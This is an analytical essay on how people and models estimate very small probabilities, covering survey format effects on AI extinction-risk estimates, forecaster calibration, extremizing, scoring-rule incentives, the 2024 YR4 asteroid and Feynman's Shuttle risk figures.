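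Some readers of the Institute's announcement thought the format alone could change people's answers. People mostly see percentages in the middle of the scale, as in election forecasts, and see odds in connection with lotteries. To many, 0.1 percent sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, although the two are equal. On this view, a respondent starts with a phrase such as "extremely unlikely but not impossible" and looks for a number that sounds like it, which might be 1 percent on one form and one in a million on the other.

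A third possibility is that people answer in whole percentages, even where the form allows decimals. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 must then choose between 0, which means impossible, and 1 percent, which is ten times too high. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group, reports that when it asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent. People may have been using the smallest whole number above zero for anything very unlikely, although some may have believed 1 percent. Rounding cannot explain the whole gap, however. The median answer in the same poll was about 15 percent, and the college graduates' was 2 percent. Someone who believes the chance is one in 30 million would round it to 0 percent, or to 1 percent if they rounded up.

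One reader proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the examples from that of the format. One group would see the rare examples written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003 percent, and would answer in percentages. The other would see more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100), and would answer in odds. The first group should give lower estimates if the examples caused the fall, and the second group should if the format did. The experiment would be cheap to run, but until someone runs it, the fall of six orders of magnitude has no agreed explanation.

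### Would experts and superforecasters do the same?

The Institute did not ask the tournament's participants for odds. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the staff but that it was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed careful views on these risks and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than the public. The critic who had raised the problem agreed that the effect was probably smaller but pointed out that it could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the employee would be right, but the published estimates would still be nearly worthless as measures of how large the risks are.

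Some evidence supports the employee. Superforecasters did use very small percentages when they thought them appropriate. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 as 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, so a habit of answering in whole numbers can't have kept their estimate for 2100 at 0.38 percent. The public is also a poor proxy for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the first 38 tournament questions to resolve, the educated public sample scored as low as a forecaster at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But that result is about accuracy, and someone who is accurate on short-range questions can still be influenced by the form of a question about 2100.

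A few participants went lower still. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an independent analysis of the tournament data, reports 31 answers of exactly zero to four questions about extinction. These made up 3 to 6 percent of the answers, and superforecasters gave 25 of them. Some participants may have meant "too small to bother with", which is easy to write as 0 on a percentage form. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* also reports that the 5th percentile of the remaining answers for extinction from AI was about 1 in 80 million a year. That comes to roughly one in a million by 2100. The median college graduate, when asked for odds, gave a figure nearly thirty times lower.

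Expertise does not in general remove format effects. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions as "by what year is there a 10 percent chance?" and others as "what is the chance within ten years?" These are logically equivalent ways of finding points on one curve, but the wording affected the answers to every forecasting question, and the paper averaged over the two. Both versions used ordinary percentages, so the result is little evidence of how far an expert's 3 percent would fall if she had to write it as odds.

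The employee's point about considered views also raises a problem. An expert who has told colleagues "3 percent" for years will probably convert it to 1 in 33 when asked for odds. Her answers would agree only because she remembered the first number, which she may have chosen because it sounded suitably low as a percentage. A fair test would randomly assign experts who had not yet settled on a figure to one format or the other.

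### Remedies and the few trials of them

Asking for "1 in X" removes the gap between 0 and 1 percent, but the college graduates show that it can move the answers without making them any more trustworthy. A logarithmic scale has the same advantage and a similar weakness. *The Improbability Scale* defines its measure as

IS = −log₁₀(p)

where p is the probability. A chance of 1 percent scores 2, 5 percent scores 1.3, and a Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. Equal steps stand for equal ratios, so 1 and 5 percent are as far apart as 0.01 and 0.05 percent. On a slider, however, someone with no idea may click near the middle. The middle of an ordinary percentage slider is 50 percent. The middle of a logarithmic slider that runs from certainty to one in a billion is about 1 in 32,000, and if the designer extends it to one in a trillion, the middle becomes one in a million.

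In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), specialists in cancer of the oesophagus marked their probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They found that the line gave them very little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks so that they looked pleasing. The researchers then asked them to picture 100 patients with particular characteristics, but the disease is so rare in the Netherlands that they found this almost impossible. Counting patients out of 100 also cannot express a probability between 0 and 1 percent. The specialists had trouble with lotteries too. In this method, an expert compares a bet on the event with a lottery whose odds are known, and the researcher adjusts the odds until the expert has no preference. The specialists often found the situations too rare or too unethical to imagine betting on.

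Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared three ways of answering in a health survey: typing a number, using a visual scale from 0 to 100 percent, and using a version of that scale on which a magnifier appeared when people clicked. Both visual scales reduced answers of 0, 50 and 100 percent, especially among people who were less good with numbers. Since the plain scale did this too, the reduction can't be attributed to the magnifier. Where the methods differed in validity, the visual scales seemed slightly better, but the study tested validity by whether answers correlated with health behaviour and outcomes, which is evidence of discrimination, not calibration.

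Another remedy is to compare the event with others of known frequency. A forecaster decides whether extinction is more or less likely than death by lightning, then moves to another reference event until she has narrowed the range. In a similar method, ranking, she puts all the events in order before giving any of them a number. Both methods rely on comparing risks, which is the kind of judgment that held up best in the survey, where the ratio between the two risks stayed roughly the same. But the reference events may be what lowered the college graduates' estimates, so a trial would have to vary the list and check whether the answers change with it. The events also need exact definitions. *The Improbability Scale* puts the chance of being struck by lightning in a given year at about 1 in 250,000, which is about 1 in 3,000 over eighty years. The Institute's figure of 1 in 300,000 was the lifetime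 chance of being killed by lightning. A forecaster who remembers only that the reference event involved lightning could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Breaking an event into successive steps keeps each answer in the familiar part of the percentage scale. Five steps with a 10 percent chance each, given the ones before, multiply to 1 in 100,000. For extinction, one suggestion is to ask about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, then about the chance that it goes on to kill 90 percent, then 99, and so on down to the few thousand survivors that the tournament counted as extinction. Its proposer expected this to lower the estimates considerably. It may, but small errors also multiply. If the forecaster says 20 percent at each of the five steps instead of 10, the result is 32 times too high, and if she leaves out a second route to the same disaster, it will be too low. (Dividing an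 event into alternative causes instead of steps tends to raise the total, as Tversky and Koehler found.)

A simpler aid is to show people what their answers imply. Someone who estimates a 1 percent chance of extinction from all biological causes and a 0.8 percent chance from natural pandemics would see that she attributes 80 percent of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could revise either number. This can catch contradictions, but it would not have caught the one in the college graduates' answers, because each set of medians is coherent on its own.

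### The Institute's project on low probabilities

In September 2023 Avital Morris and the Institute set out plans to test whether forecasters can handle very small probabilities. They thought that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but give it too much weight once asked to think about it, so asking about it distorts the estimate.

The plan was to give top forecasters two tests, with incentives to do well. One would check whether their judgments of very unlikely events contradicted each other. The other would use simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true probabilities. The second is more informative, since judgments can be consistent with one another and still badly calibrated. A simulation also avoids the shortage of outcomes, because a researcher can run it a million times and count how often an event happens. Skill in a simulated world may not carry over to wars and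 pandemics, however. The Institute was also trying out comparisons with reference events such as lightning.

Part of the motive was an argument some people make for precaution, that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. One reader objected that people mostly make the opposite mistake, writing 0.001 percent for things that are far less likely. That is plausible for percentages. But when the college graduates answered in odds, their typical answer was below 0.00001 percent, so the likely direction of error may depend on whether people answer in percentages or odds.

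A year later the Institute had no solution. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which appeared after July 2025, still lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. The Institute does not appear to have published results from the project since.

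### What a minimum forecast does to the record

Forecasting platforms also impose a response scale, and its limits affect any calibration study that uses their data. When a site accepts nothing below 1 percent, an entry of 1 percent means "1 percent or less", which statisticians call censored data.

Suppose a site's minimum forecast is 1 percent, and a forecaster enters it on 1,000 questions. She believes the probability is 1 percent on 200 of them and 0.1 percent on the other 800, and these probabilities are correct. About 2.8 of the events will happen, or 0.28 percent, so she will appear to overpredict rare events by a factor of 3.6. If the minimum were 0.1 percent, she could enter what she believes, and both groups of forecasts would be calibrated. But the site would still record a belief of 1 in 15 million as 0.1 percent, which is 15,000 times larger.

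The limit can also make discrimination look better than it is. If this forecaster's 5 percent forecasts are also well calibrated, those events will happen 18 times as often as the ones she recorded at 1 percent, rather than five times as often. Another forecaster might recognise the near-impossible events but be unable to tell 1 percent chances from 5 percent chances among the rest. The events she recorded at 5 percent would still happen clearly more often than those she recorded at 1 percent, because the second group would include all the near-impossible events. This may explain some of the 25-fold contrast in the solar flare forecasts.

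The limit reduces the penalty for overconfidence. A volunteer who would have called an outcome impossible has to enter 1 percent on one site and 0.1 percent on another. If the event happens, her logarithmic penalty is 4.6 on the first site and 6.9 on the second, instead of infinite. Average scores from sites with different limits are therefore not comparable for extreme probabilities, even for the same forecaster on the same questions. A platform could keep its minimum for scoring and add a box for forecasters who would have gone lower, so that analysts could tell who meant 1 percent and who entered it only because of the limit.

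## When skilled forecasters go to the extremes

The Good Judgment Project let its forecasters enter 0 and 100 percent, and they often did. Friedman and colleagues report that these two values made up 19 percent of their data, or roughly 169,000 forecasts, including those from superforecasters. Moore and colleagues, whose data leave out most of the superforecasters, found complete certainty in only 7.8 percent of forecasts. The absence of most superforecasters probably explains part of the gap. The questions may explain another part, since Moore and colleagues included some with more than two possible answers, and people are less likely to be certain about those.

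The best forecasters gave more extreme probabilities, and in the correct direction. On the median question, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.032, compared with 0.121 for forecasters as a whole. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it about 18 percent throughout would score 0.032, and one who gave it about 35 percent throughout would score 0.121. So superforecasters moved further towards the right answer, or moved sooner, but a forecaster could get either score without giving a probability near 1 percent.

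AI Impacts makes a similar calculation for the best superforecaster of the second year, who scored 0.14 on Brier's original scale. Someone who was 93 percent confident on every question, and right 93 percent of the time, would score 0.13. A forecaster could therefore have matched the best score of that year without giving any probability below 5 percent or above 95 percent.

AI Impacts first reported that superforecasters lost accuracy when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 percent, and concluded that they were making real use of every number from 0 to 100. It later added a note that the correct figure was probably 10 percent, which is also the figure in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Rounding to the nearest 10 percent changes 44 percent to 40 as well as 1 percent to 0, so the loss of accuracy could have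 come from anywhere on the scale.

### Early and late extremes

Many extreme forecasts are easy because the deadline is close. Suppose that presidents of a certain kind lose office in 10 percent of years, at a steady rate. With ninety days left, the chance that one of them will lose office before the deadline is 2.6 percent. With two weeks left it is 0.4 percent, and on the last day it is 0.03 percent. A forecaster who knows only the base rate and the date can lower her forecast from 10 percent to 1 and then to 0, and she will nearly always be right.

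The timing of forecasts complicates any comparison between 1 percent and 5 percent forecasts in a tournament. If people make most of their 5 percent forecasts a few months before the deadline and most of their 1 percent forecasts in the last few weeks, the events they put at 1 percent will happen less often, even if they can't tell which presidents are more likely to lose office. To test whether they can, an analyst would have to compare forecasts made the same number of days before the deadline.

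Friedman and colleagues' totals limit how many of the extreme forecasts could have been this easy. They counted 109,240 lay-ups, the easy extreme forecasts from a question's last two weeks. Even if every lay-up was exactly 0 or 100 percent, about 60,000 of the 169,000 forecasts of certainty were not lay-ups. At least a third therefore came more than two weeks before closing, and probably more, because some of the lay-ups must have been forecasts of 1 or 2 percent.

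The lay-ups were often trivial. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft of the same study, covers 764,448 forecasts. On four questions, every lay-up that superforecasters entered was exactly zero, and every one was right. Their Brier score on those forecasts was therefore zero, and any rounding made it infinitely worse in proportional terms. The researchers had to drop the four questions when averaging the proportional changes. They had already removed 8,509 forecasts made after the event had happened but before the organisers closed the question.

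Evidence on earlier forecasts is thinner. Friedman and colleagues sorted the remaining forecasts into those made less than 29 days before closing, 29 to 83 days before, and earlier still. Precision helped less at longer horizons, but it still helped. They also report that the middle group contained many accurate low-probability forecasts. This is the best sign in these data that some forecasters were justified in giving low probabilities one to three months ahead, but it is not conclusive, because "low" could mean 10 percent as easily as 1 percent.

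The draft's results for forecasters as a whole are less encouraging. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts from 0 to 5 percent to the middle of that range, accuracy did not suffer, and many of the estimates improved. They attribute this to protection against overconfidence. That explanation makes sense for forecasts of 0 percent, which rounding raises. But rounding also lowers forecasts of 4 and 5 percent, which improves their scores whenever the event does not happen. Some of the gain could therefore have come from correcting overprediction.

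### People who were sure and wrong

Psychologists documented misplaced certainty long before the tournaments. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Knowing with Certainty*, asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two causes of death kills more Americans. Each person chose an answer and then stated the odds that it was right:

| Stated odds of being right | Implied chance of being wrong | Share that were wrong |
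|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 10% |

Participants made fewer mistakes when they stated higher odds, so they had some ability to discriminate. But from the first row to the last, the implied chance of error falls by a factor of ten thousand, while the actual error rate falls by less than a factor of three. Participants were also willing to bet money on their odds, so they seem to have meant them.

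These were questions of fact, and people may make less extreme errors when they forecast. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) show that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 for events they think of as knowable in principle than for events they think of as random. The figures in a table of causes of death are more knowable than next year's coups. The response format may also have contributed to the extreme errors, because people who can write any odds they like can reach a million to one by adding a few zeros, as the college graduates did when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about extinction.

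For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 forecasts from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. According to Nate Silver's summary in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 15 percent of the events that the experts said had no chance of happening did happen, and about 25 percent of those they called certain did not. Most of the questions offered three possible outcomes, so an outcome picked at random would have happened about a third of the time, roughly twice as often as the outcomes the experts ruled out.

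The 15 percent is very close to the 16 percent that Moore and colleagues found for outcomes that tournament volunteers called impossible, even though the conditions were very different. The volunteers forecast months ahead and were ranked on a leaderboard. Tetlock's experts often forecast years ahead, and he had promised them anonymity to get them to take part. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people make more cautious claims when they know they will be scored. The volunteers' average calibration fits that idea, but their forecasts of certainty don't fit it well.

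In the 2005 study, more confident forecasters tended to do worse. Tetlock called the weaker forecasters hedgehogs, people who apply one big idea to everything and are sure of their own skill. The better ones, whom he called foxes, drew on many sources and doubted how well they could predict anything. The pattern looks reversed in the tournament, where the superforecasters' extreme probabilities were the most accurate.

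The way a forecaster arrives at an extreme number may reconcile the two. A hedgehog can get to zero on the day a question opens because her theory rules the event out, whereas superforecasters tended to get there in stages. Mellers and colleagues found that how often people updated their forecasts was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. A forecaster who has moved from 15 percent to 8 to 3 to 1 as the news came in and the deadline approached has better grounds for the last number than someone who started there. This is a conjecture, because nobody seems to have directly compared 1 percent forecasts reached in these two ways.

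### Pushing a group's forecast outward

Individuals who call things impossible are often overconfident, but the average of many people's forecasts tends to have the opposite fault and lie too close to 50 percent. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the combined forecast p away from 50 percent with the formula

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

On the log-odds scale this simply multiplies the forecast by a. An exponent above 1 moves it towards the nearer end of the scale, and an exponent below 1 moves it back towards the middle. The effect on small probabilities is drastic:

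| Group's forecast | a = 1.5 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.28% | 0.015% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Extremizing never changes the order of a set of forecasts, so it cannot help a group that confuses 1 percent events with 5 percent events. It only widens the relative gaps between forecasts. With an exponent of 2, the ratio between forecasts of 5 percent and 1 percent rises from 5 to 27.

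*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged forecasts need to be moved closer to zero or one. The first reason is that the probability scale is compressed at its ends, so random errors don't cancel. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance, and half the forecasters say 0.2 percent while the other half say 5 percent. Each group is off by a factor of five, in opposite directions, but the average is 2.6 percent. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities largely removes the problem, and in this case gives 1.0 percent. Using the median also avoids it.

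The second reason applies however the analyst averages the forecasts. Each forecaster knows that she has only some of the relevant information, so she makes a less extreme forecast, but the group has more information than any of its members. Suppose a type of event happens 10 percent of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9. Five forecasters each know a different fact, and each fact halves the odds. Each forecaster then says 1 to 18, or 5.3 percent, and so does the average. Someone who knew all five facts would halve the odds five times, to 1 to 288, or 0.35 percent. Raising the average odds to the power of 1.96 gives the same result.

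The Good Judgment Project used both ideas. According to Mellers and colleagues, its method combined forecasts on the log-odds scale and then applied a single exponent, which the researchers estimated from past results. It also gave less weight to old forecasts and more weight to forecasts from people who had been accurate or had put in more effort.

Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's algorithm with a 35 percent improvement over unweighted averaging. That gain reflects the whole algorithm, including the weights, so it is unclear how much the extremizing exponent contributed. They also report that the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. Extremizing cannot have contributed to that figure, because it never moves a forecast across 50 percent.

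Teams of superforecasters should need less extremizing, since their members already share what they know. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that extremizing helped these teams less than it helped ordinary forecasters. By the same logic, applying the usual exponent to a superforecaster team's 1 percent would count the shared information twice.

The formula has a deeper problem with small probabilities because it treats 50 percent as the point of ignorance. For a rare event, someone who knows nothing about the particular case should start from the base rate. Suppose each of the five forecasters has a private fact that doubles the odds instead of halving them. Each then says 2 to 9, or 18 percent. Together their facts imply odds of 32 to 9, or 78 percent, but an exponent of 2 moves the average the wrong way, from 18 percent down to 4.7 percent. If all five have only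 looked up the same table, 10 percent is already correct, and the exponent turns it into 1.2 percent.

A good overall score would not reveal such errors. Suppose the group's 70 percent forecasts should be 84 percent, while its 5 percent forecasts are already calibrated. An exponent of 2 corrects the former but makes the latter too extreme. Each corrected forecast improves the expected Brier score by 0.021, and each distorted one worsens it by 0.0022. One correction therefore offsets nine distortions, so an analyst who picks the exponent with the best average score could choose 2 and not notice the errors in the tail. IARPA's preference for questions with answers between 10 and 90 percent makes this more likely because it increases the number of middling forecasts in the data.

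The choice of exponent also matters far more near zero. Raising it from 1.5 to 3 divides the adjusted forecast by three when the group's original forecast is 30 percent, and by about a thousand when the original is 1 percent. To adjust a 1 percent forecast meaningfully, a researcher would need a very precise estimate of the exponent and would also have to assume that the same exponent suits the whole probability scale.

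Testing the correction at 5 percent would not be very hard. If 59 such questions passed without an event, that would be enough to rule out a true rate of 5 percent, and this would happen 85 percent of the time if the extremized figure of 0.28 percent were right. For group forecasts of 1 percent, the test would take 299 questions. Neither Mellers and colleagues nor Tetlock and colleagues report such a test. Until someone does one, an analyst has good reason to extremize a crowd's forecast of 30 percent but little reason to extremize a forecast of 1 percent.

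### When it pays to hedge or exaggerate

A forecaster who thinks the chance is somewhere between 0.01 and 1 percent has to enter one number. Some argue that under the logarithmic score she should enter the top of her range, because the penalty has no upper limit when an event given a very low probability happens. If so, the scoring rule would lead forecasters to overpredict unlikely events.

The argument fails for anyone who wants the best expected score. If the true chance is p and she says f, her expected penalty is

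−p × ln f − (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This is a straight line in p. If she is unsure about p, her expected penalty is therefore the same as if p were certain to equal its average, and her best forecast is that average. The same is true of the Brier score. Suppose she thinks that 0.01 percent and 1 percent are equally likely to be the true chance. The average is 0.505 percent, and the table shows what she loses by saying something else:

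| What she says | Position in her range | Extra expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Bottom | 0.0149 |
| 0.1% | Middle on a logarithmic scale | 0.0041 |
| 0.505% | Average | 0 |
| 1% | Top | 0.0015 |

The claim is partly right, though. A forecaster who could choose only the bottom, middle or top of her range should choose the top, because the average of a range that covers several orders of magnitude lies close to the upper end. An honest forecaster will therefore look as if she is playing safe, even though she isn't. She has no reason to add a further margin for the unlimited penalty, because the formula already includes it.

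Hedging makes sense for a forecaster who cares about more than her average score. Suppose a firm dismisses anyone who receives a penalty above 3 on a single question. The lowest safe forecast is then 5 percent. An employee who believes the probability is 1 percent raises her expected penalty by only about 0.025 per question if she says 5 percent, a small sacrifice to keep her job. Public experts face a similar incentive even without a formal score, because people remember a 1 percent forecast for an event that happened far more often than a 5 percent forecast for one that didn't.

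The Brier score, which IARPA used, creates a different problem because it barely penalizes small errors near zero. A volunteer who thinks an event has a 1 percent chance but enters 0 worsens her expected score by only 0.0001. This is probably one reason 0 and 100 were so common. In their 2015 draft, Friedman and colleagues write that mistaken forecasts of zero appear "several times" in the data, but Moore and colleagues' percentages imply about 6,000 wrong forecasts made with complete certainty.

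Exaggeration can be the best strategy in a contest that rewards only first place. Suppose 101 people forecast 20 independent events, and all correctly believe that each event has a 5 percent chance. If everyone forecasts 5 percent, they tie, and each has a 1 in 101 chance of the prize. If one of them instead forecasts 0 for every event, she has a 36 percent chance of winning outright, because that is the chance that none of the events happens. Otherwise she comes last. Her expected Brier score is only 0.0025 worse per question, but her chance of the prize is about 36 times as high. Changing to the logarithmic score wouldn't deter her, because she loses only the prize, even if her penalty is infinite.

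But if the other hundred all say 0, the best reply is an honest 5 percent, which wins whenever at least one event happens, or 64 percent of the time. Forecasters in such a contest gain by differing from the crowd, so exaggerating helps only as long as the crowd is honest. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) finds that someone who wants to beat another forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, and that well-calibrated people who do this will look overconfident. Some of the volunteers' misplaced certainty may therefore have been strategic, and their private beliefs may have been better than their forecasts.

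The superforecaster title went to so few people each year that an ambitious volunteer had some reason to gamble. But gambling can't explain most superforecasters' success, because most lucky gamblers would have lost the title a year later, and according to AI Impacts about 70 percent of superforecasters kept it. An organiser can remove the temptation by awarding the prize by lottery, with each person's chance of winning proportional to her score. She then maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score, which she does by stating what she believes.

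## Small probabilities derived from models, and the chance that the model is wrong

The rules of a lottery draw can fix a ticket's chance of winning at one in a million, and the organisers can test the machine that picks the balls, so believing that figure doesn't require a record of past forecasts. Calculations like this can justify probabilities far smaller than any forecaster's record could support, provided they describe the real process. Any doubt about that limits how small a probability anyone should accept.

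### An asteroid that reached 3 percent

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Automated systems soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of the chance then rose for seven weeks and collapsed in five days:

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
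| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The first two figures come from Borzych's review for NASA, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025). The others come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and *Final Notification* (2025) by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which issues a warning when the chance of an impact passes 1 percent.

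Astronomers get these numbers by working out which orbits fit the observed positions and following them forward to 2032. The impact probability is the share of those orbits that hit Earth, weighted by how likely each orbit is. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line a million kilometres long, all equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if Earth is on the line, it covers 1.3 percent of the length. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.2 percent, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the probability drops to almost zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern.

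Each change was informative because specific observations had ruled out some of the possible orbits. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, attribute the fall to observations in the second half of February, mostly from some of the largest ground-based telescopes. They also recall that the impact probability for the asteroid Apophis reached almost 3 percent in 2004. Astronomers then found Apophis in archived images from three months before its discovery and ruled out the impact within days.

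A probability can nearly triple in three weeks, then fall to almost nothing, and still have been well calibrated, so long as the average of its possible future values always equals its present value. Under that condition, a probability of 1.2 percent has at most a 39 percent chance of ever reaching 3.1 percent (1.2 divided by 3.1), so a rise of that size is not very surprising. Two weeks before the peak, Farnocchia (2025), one of NASA's orbit specialists, said in the presentation *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* that the probability would most likely fall below 0.1 percent but in the worst case would exceed 20 percent.

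The same rule points to a small inconsistency. According to Borzych, Farnocchia calculated around the middle of January that the probability had a 70 percent chance of passing 1 percent. If NASA's estimate was then near the 0.55 percent of 21 January, that chance could not have been more than 55 percent. At about that time, two European centres using their own methods had estimates of 0.99 and 0.89 percent, so the models disagreed by nearly a factor of two. The three centres compared how they weighted observations and which ones they rejected, and their results moved closer together. They also agreed that they should all cross 1 percent at the same time. Their later agreement is a good check against arithmetic mistakes but a weaker one against errors in the observations, because all three used the same ones.

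The model can't be tested against actual impacts, because there have been far too few alerts. Farnocchia offers a rough check using a base rate. Asteroids of this size hit Earth about once in 5,000 years, so if one in a hundred alerts at the 1 percent level ends in an impact, such alerts should come about once in 50 years. There has been one in the past two decades, which is consistent with that rate but is weak evidence.

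The positions that the model predicts provide better evidence. By March 2025 astronomers had almost ruled out an impact on Earth, but the asteroid still had a chance of hitting the Moon, which they later put at 4.3 percent. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026. The old orbit had put it at −269,000 kilometres on one axis in 2032, with a standard error of 23,000 kilometres. It would hit the Moon if it passed between −260,500 and −257,870 kilometres, and a normal distribution gives that range a probability of 4.2 percent, almost exactly the published figure. The new observations moved the estimate to −280,610 kilometres, a shift of half the old standard error, and cut the standard error to 720 kilometres.

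The nearest position that would hit the Moon was now 28 standard errors away. Taken literally, the normal curve puts the chance of an impact below 1 in 10¹⁷⁰. NASA is wise to say only that the new data rule out an impact, since a software fault or a misread image is far more likely than 1 in 10¹⁷⁰.

### The Space Shuttle

Some tiny probabilities are supported by much less evidence. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's 1986 report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100, while managers estimated 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

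The higher estimates agreed with past experience. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care could bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle's main engines had had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per flight. NASA's engineers estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management 1 in 100,000.

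NASA managers argued that the record of unmanned rockets did not apply, because with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers also had a mathematical model of the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights, and the failure of one later destroyed Challenger. The gas had eroded one seal by a third of its radius. In tests, a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected any erosion, and the model was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, with some data points at twice the value on the curve.

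NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of 1 in 68 flights. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, the probability of two or more losses was 39 percent. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, it was about one in a million. Feynman collected these estimates after Challenger was lost, so the 110 later flights are a fairer test. One of them ended in a loss. The probability of at least one loss in those flights was 67 percent at the engineers' rate and 0.1 percent at the managers'.

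Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 5 percent, so they don't establish that the engineers' number was exactly right. The later flights also did not carry quite the same risk, because NASA redesigned the boosters after 1986. But two accidents were enough to refute the managers' figure. Confirming it would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

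Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what a reader should do with a very small calculated probability. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Here X is the catastrophe, and the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose an argument for one in a billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 percent if it is. The total is

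0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure. The formula also matters for less extreme claims. If an argument for 0.1 percent has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 20 percent if it is, the total is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0209

or 2.1 percent. About 96 percent of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, so further work on the original 0.1 percent would hardly change the answer. Ord and colleagues use a milder example of their own, in which the risk after a flaw is only 1 in 1,000, and one in a billion becomes one in a million.

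They divide possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age from its heat before anyone knew of radioactivity. The model may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. Or someone may miscalculate, as when a Mars probe was lost because one program used imperial units and another expected metric.

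Errors in research and in high-stakes work are too common to ignore when a model gives a probability of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it.

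Their main test case is particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One safety study of an American collider put the risk from such matter below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is smaller than the chance of error in any human argument.

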